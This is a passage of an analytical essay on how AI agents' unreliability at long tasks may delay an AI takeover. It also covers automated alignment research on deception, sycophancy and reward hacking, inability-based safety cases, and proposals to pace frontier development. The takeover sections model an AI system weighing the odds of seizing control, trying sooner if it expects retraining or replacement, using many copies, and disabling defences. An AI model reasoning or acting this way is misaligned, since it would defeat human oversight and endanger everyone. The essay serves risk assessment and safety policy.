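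A declining failure rate makes success at short tasks less certain, but it also makes success at very long tasks more likely. A task ten times as long as the 50% horizon would succeed once in about 1,000 attempts if the failure rate were constant, and once in 16 if k were 0.6. (The human k is about 0.37, which would make it one in five.) For takeover, this second effect may matter more. The table shows when a plan of fixed length would reach various chances of success, in months before or after the chance reaches 50%:

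| Chance of success | Constant rate, doubling every 4 months | Constant rate, doubling every 7 months | k = 0.6, doubling every 4 months | k = 0.6, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 before | 19 before | 18 before | 32 before |
| 10% | 7 before | 12 before | 12 before | 20 before |
| 80% | 7 after | 11 after | 11 after | 19 after |
| 99% | 24 after | 43 after | 41 after | 71 after |

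A bank might reasonably wait for the last row before letting an agent run its payments alone. People who want to avoid a takeover should care about the first row, because even a 1% chance of permanently losing control of the future is a large risk. The lag of 24 to 43 months is therefore not a safe period, because a takeover attempt during it would be more likely to succeed than to fail, though not certain to.

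An AI system's willingness to attempt a takeover at poor odds may depend on how long it can wait. A system that could safely wait might do so until it had a 99% chance of success, since it could lose everything if it failed. One that expected its developer to retrain or replace it within months would have less to lose by trying.

### What lengthens or shortens the protection

The formulas describe software tasks that an agent attempts once, with nobody trying to stop it. A takeover would differ in several ways.

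If an agent fails at a constant rate during a task, noticing and repairing nine in ten of the errors that now ruin its attempts would cut that rate to a tenth and make its time horizon ten times as long. That equals 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months of progress. Better error-checking alone could therefore remove much of the protection that unreliability provides. METR's tasks already let agents correct the errors they notice, so this gain would have to come from errors they currently miss.

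**Copies and repeated attempts.** A developer might run many thousands of copies of a model. If each takeover attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. But if each failure also had a 10% chance of alerting people who then stopped all further attempts, the chance of at least one success would be only about 9%, even with no other limit on the number of attempts.

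The reason the failure rate declines also matters. Agents may make most of their mistakes while working out what a task requires. If so, passing a long plan from one fresh copy to another could lower its chance of success, because each copy would start with the high early failure rate. With a k of 0.6, one agent would have a 20% chance of completing a plan four times as long as its 50% horizon, while four copies in relay would have a 6% chance. But the failure rate could also decline because METR's tasks differ in difficulty, and agents fail early at the ones they can't do at all, leaving the ones they can. In that case, many of the failures reflect missing abilities, which neither more attempts nor more copies would fix.

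Suppose a takeover plan depends on one irreversible step that works half the time and can't be retried, such as disabling a defence before anyone reacts. The plan's chance of success can't exceed 50%, however long the tasks the system learns to complete. The protection would last until the system improved at that step or found a way around it, and general progress on long tasks would be little help in predicting when that might happen.

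**Human resistance.** Opponents would raise the failure rate, perhaps a great deal. But merely tripling it would delay a takeover by only 1.6 doublings, or 6 to 11 months, because steady exponential growth soon makes up for any fixed disadvantage. The delay would be longer if resistance strengthened along with the AI systems, for example because defenders used AI too. Resistance could also make the failure rate rise during a takeover as the attempt became more visible, whereas the rate falls in a software project once the agent has understood it.

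If METR is right that models at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as before, and the same applies to time horizons, a doubling could take two months instead of four. The lag between a 50% and a 99% chance of success would then be 12 months under the constant-rate formula. But Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. A slowdown that made doublings take seven months again would add 31 months to the 12-month lag.

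METR's tasks are mostly software and research, where AI is strong, and time horizons can be much shorter on other kinds of tasks. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons says that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that even the software tasks overstate the models' abilities. When Kwa and colleagues divided their tasks by how closely they resembled messy real-world work, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

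A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. METR found that a doubling time of seven months was roughly typical across nine benchmarks, from mathematics to self-driving. At that pace, the gap would provide another 37 to 47 months of protection if the plan can't avoid the task. But the comparison dates from 2025, and agents have since become much better at desktop tasks. The objection about messy work has held up better. Most of a takeover would be messier than fixing software, so METR's horizons probably overstate how close an AI system is to completing one. Even a tenfold overstatement, though, would add only 3.3 doublings, or about one to two years.

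### How the protection would end

If the gaps persist, protection could last well beyond these estimates, but its end would be hard to predict. A plan might need research, hacking and negotiation, and a system's horizon for negotiation might be a fiftieth of its horizon for the other two. If all three horizons doubled every four months, negotiation would reach any given level about 23 months after the others. Developers' tests would mostly track research and hacking, because they are easier to score, so the published horizons would be a poor guide to negotiation, the skill still limiting the system.

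The delay could also end suddenly if someone agreed to negotiate on the system's behalf. The system would have kept getting better at research and hacking in the meantime, so a persistent gap can provide more time but also lead to a more dangerous system when the delay ends.

If the gaps close together, no ability lags behind the rest, and the horizon for long tasks becomes a better guide to the danger. But the danger could grow quickly. With a constant failure rate, a plan goes from a 1% chance of success to a 50% chance in 2.7 doublings of the horizon. That takes 11 months at the recent pace, or between five and six months if progress is twice as fast. The chance can rise even more steeply if the plan depends on several abilities that improve at the same time.

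Assessments may be too slow to keep up with the risk. Anthropic's report covered six months, and METR's review of its misalignment section appeared about three months after that period ended. If a plan had a 1% chance of success in July, three months later it would have a 6% chance if AI time horizons doubled every four months, or a 20% chance if they doubled every two. Cotra argues that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

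## What would each outcome mean for safety work?

The value of a period in which AI systems are too unreliable to take over depends on how people use it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says that developing advanced AI safely depends on three things: safety progress (the ability to build more capable systems safely), risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting the danger), and capability restraint (holding development back when safety requires it). Whether the capability gaps close or persist affects all three.

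### AI systems as safety researchers

A system that is excellent at running experiments but bad at long plans could do a lot of alignment research (work on preventing misalignment) while still unable to take over. Anthropic says automating this research matters more as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace.

In April 2026, nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as

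(student's score − teacher's score) / (score after training on correct answers − teacher's score).

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have by learning from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

That success carried over only partly to other settings. The agents had developed their methods on data about which chat answers people prefer. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly.

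In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and invented facts. Five agents worked on each fault for up to two days, proposing training methods, trying each one for about half an hour on a small open model, and sharing their results. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvement on three to five tests, so a method that closed 90% of the shortfall on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero, not the 60% that an ordinary average would give. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

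The best methods closed between 26% of the shortfall (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the user wants). They also helped on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

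Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model align a stronger one, which is closer to what the hope requires. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve the same audit score it was judged on, so the 65% probably overstates its success.

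These results support the hope when problems are well defined. AI systems could already do this kind of safety research cheaply, and often better than people, even though experts had rejected the same systems' open-ended research that year.

### The part that nobody can score

All of these experiments had a score to improve. Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because safety is harder to measure. A higher mathematics score is much less ambiguous than a better result on a safety test, which could mean that a model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better.

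Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research without good tests. For example, there is no test for a fault that hasn't been discovered. Some serious faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each experiment would then take days instead of half an hour, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability. Chen and colleagues also cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on hard-to-check problems because people with flawed judgement would miss the AI's errors.

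Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, ran into the same limit when he tried to automate small safety projects in early 2026. The agents could do straightforward work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but their poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. He expected that AI would soon manage many weeks of well-specified safety research. He presumed the same was true of capability research that needs little computing power, in which case safety research would get no head start.

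The earlier formula for gaps that partly have to wait for the outside world can also describe this race. Suppose that building dangerous systems and learning to make them safe would each take four years at the ordinary pace, and that AI speeds up easily checked work tenfold. Suppose also that a fifth of capability research and half of safety research are hard to check, though these shares are guesses.

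| Speed-up on hard-to-check work | Capability research takes | Safety research takes | Safety finishes late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 months | 26.4 months | 13 months |
| Twofold | 8.6 months | 14.4 months | 5.8 months |
| Tenfold | 4.8 months | 4.8 months | 0 |

If AI stays bad at hard-to-check work, safety research finishes more than a year after capabilities research, even though the two started level. If AI's judgement catches up, the lag disappears, but everything happens in under five months, leaving people hardly any time to examine the results or pass a law.

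Better tests would help in the first case. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and trying ideas to designing tests that agents can't pass by overfitting. In the example, tests good enough to cut the hard-to-check share of safety research from half to a fifth would remove the lag entirely. Chan and colleagues want companies to use evaluations and staff surveys to track separately how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research. Those figures could replace the guesses in the table.

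### Toner's case for starting early

Toner argues that if AI progress stays jagged, alignment research and defence against biological and cyber attacks could end up among the things AI does badly. She therefore wants people to push hard to use AI for these tasks now, in the hope that they become strengths. If AI were going to improve evenly, it might make sense to wait for better models first.

The history of the ARC-AGI puzzles supports her, since that gap closed quickly once researchers targeted it, much faster than AI improved at ordinary work. Developers also can't count on customers to pay for better alignment research the way they pay for better coding.

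Cyberdefence is a harder case because the skill of finding flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Chan and colleagues consider it a key question whether defenders can use such abilities before harmful uses spread. Advancing AI in this field helps only if defenders get it first and fix their systems.

If Toner is wrong and the gaps close anyway, early effort will have wasted some money and expert time on problems the next model would have solved. If she is right and everyone waits, the dangerous abilities could arrive well before the protective ones. Waiting is the worse mistake, so her advice makes sense even to someone who expects the gaps to close.

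### Safety arguments from inability

Developers also have to judge whether each new model is safe to use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments developers could make for a model's safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside measures would stop it, that it wouldn't cause one even though it could, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely less on the first argument as systems grew more powerful.

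An argument from inability has three premises: the harm requires a certain ability, the tests would reveal that ability if the model had it, and the model failed the tests. AI companies use the same reasoning when they set capability thresholds in their safety policies. Under these policies, a model below a threshold doesn't need the precautions meant for models above it.

By 2026 this argument was weakening. Anthropic and METR still relied on it when they rated the July models as low risk. But in November Anthropic said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). In an amended securities filing, the company based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast is sensible when the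 old argument might fail before the next test.

No equally convincing argument is ready to replace the argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

**If the gaps close suddenly,** an argument that a model is safe because it lacks some ability can become wrong between tests. Suppose a company reports every six months and outside review takes another three, so each conclusion has to hold for nine months. An ability that doubles every four months grows almost fivefold in that time, and one that doubles every two months grows about 23-fold. For its conclusion to hold until the next review, the company would have to show that its models fall short of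 the dangerous level by at least that factor. This requires an upper limit on what the models can do, which METR couldn't establish for Claude Mythos 5. Even a model that never changes can later do better than its tests showed, as OpenAI found when two harness settings nearly tripled a score.

**If the gaps persist,** the argument that relies on them can last longer, but only if the developer knows which gap provides the protection. The earlier plan needs eight abilities, seven of them 99% reliable and one 20% reliable, so it succeeds about 19% of the time. A tester could supply each ability in turn, through human help or better software. Supplying the weak one would raise the plan's success rate to 93%, while supplying any other would raise it by about 0.2 points. A developer who hasn't run this test could remove the protection without noticing. For example, they might train agents to catch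 their own mistakes because that makes them more useful to customers, and probably wouldn't think to repeat the safety tests afterward.

### Proposals to buy time

If safety research is likely to finish late, slowing capability research is another remedy. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to do this if necessary (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Supporters call this pacing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026) define it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI systems above a specified capability level. Leicht (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026) supports working out the details but complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice.

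The most prominent proposal came on 30 November from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. The company could still use the new model for safety research from the first day, which would give that research a head start with each generation. Amodei opposes a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

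Anthropic has taken smaller steps on its own. It has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed the initial training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Constantin reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. His group's model assumes, generously, that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Under those assumptions, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay gains only two or three days, because research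 continues during it. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

Other critics are harsher. Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total at most 12 weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution would be enough at any speed.

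Uneven capabilities also make Amodei's rule harder to apply, because someone has to decide whether a new model is significantly more capable, and it may be far better at mathematics but no better at judging research. Westover's proposed stopgap avoids that question by barring companies from using any model from the past six months for AI research. He also thinks that waiting for proof of danger means slowing down too late. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose capping the share of computing power that companies spend on capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but they think even that probably wouldn't be enough to prevent a takeover.

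Some critics oppose a slowdown or doubt that it could happen. White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, the critic Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. That prediction looks less certain now that Anthropic has delayed its own training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits on the same day, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

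China is the more serious difficulty. Lifland and colleagues point out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. But Westover puts the American lead at several months, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement. Amodei also mentions such coordination but relies on it much less. Their disagreement is largely about how long the hard-to-check part of safety research will take. If a few extra months are enough, American rules could provide them, but nobody can measure how much of that work is left.
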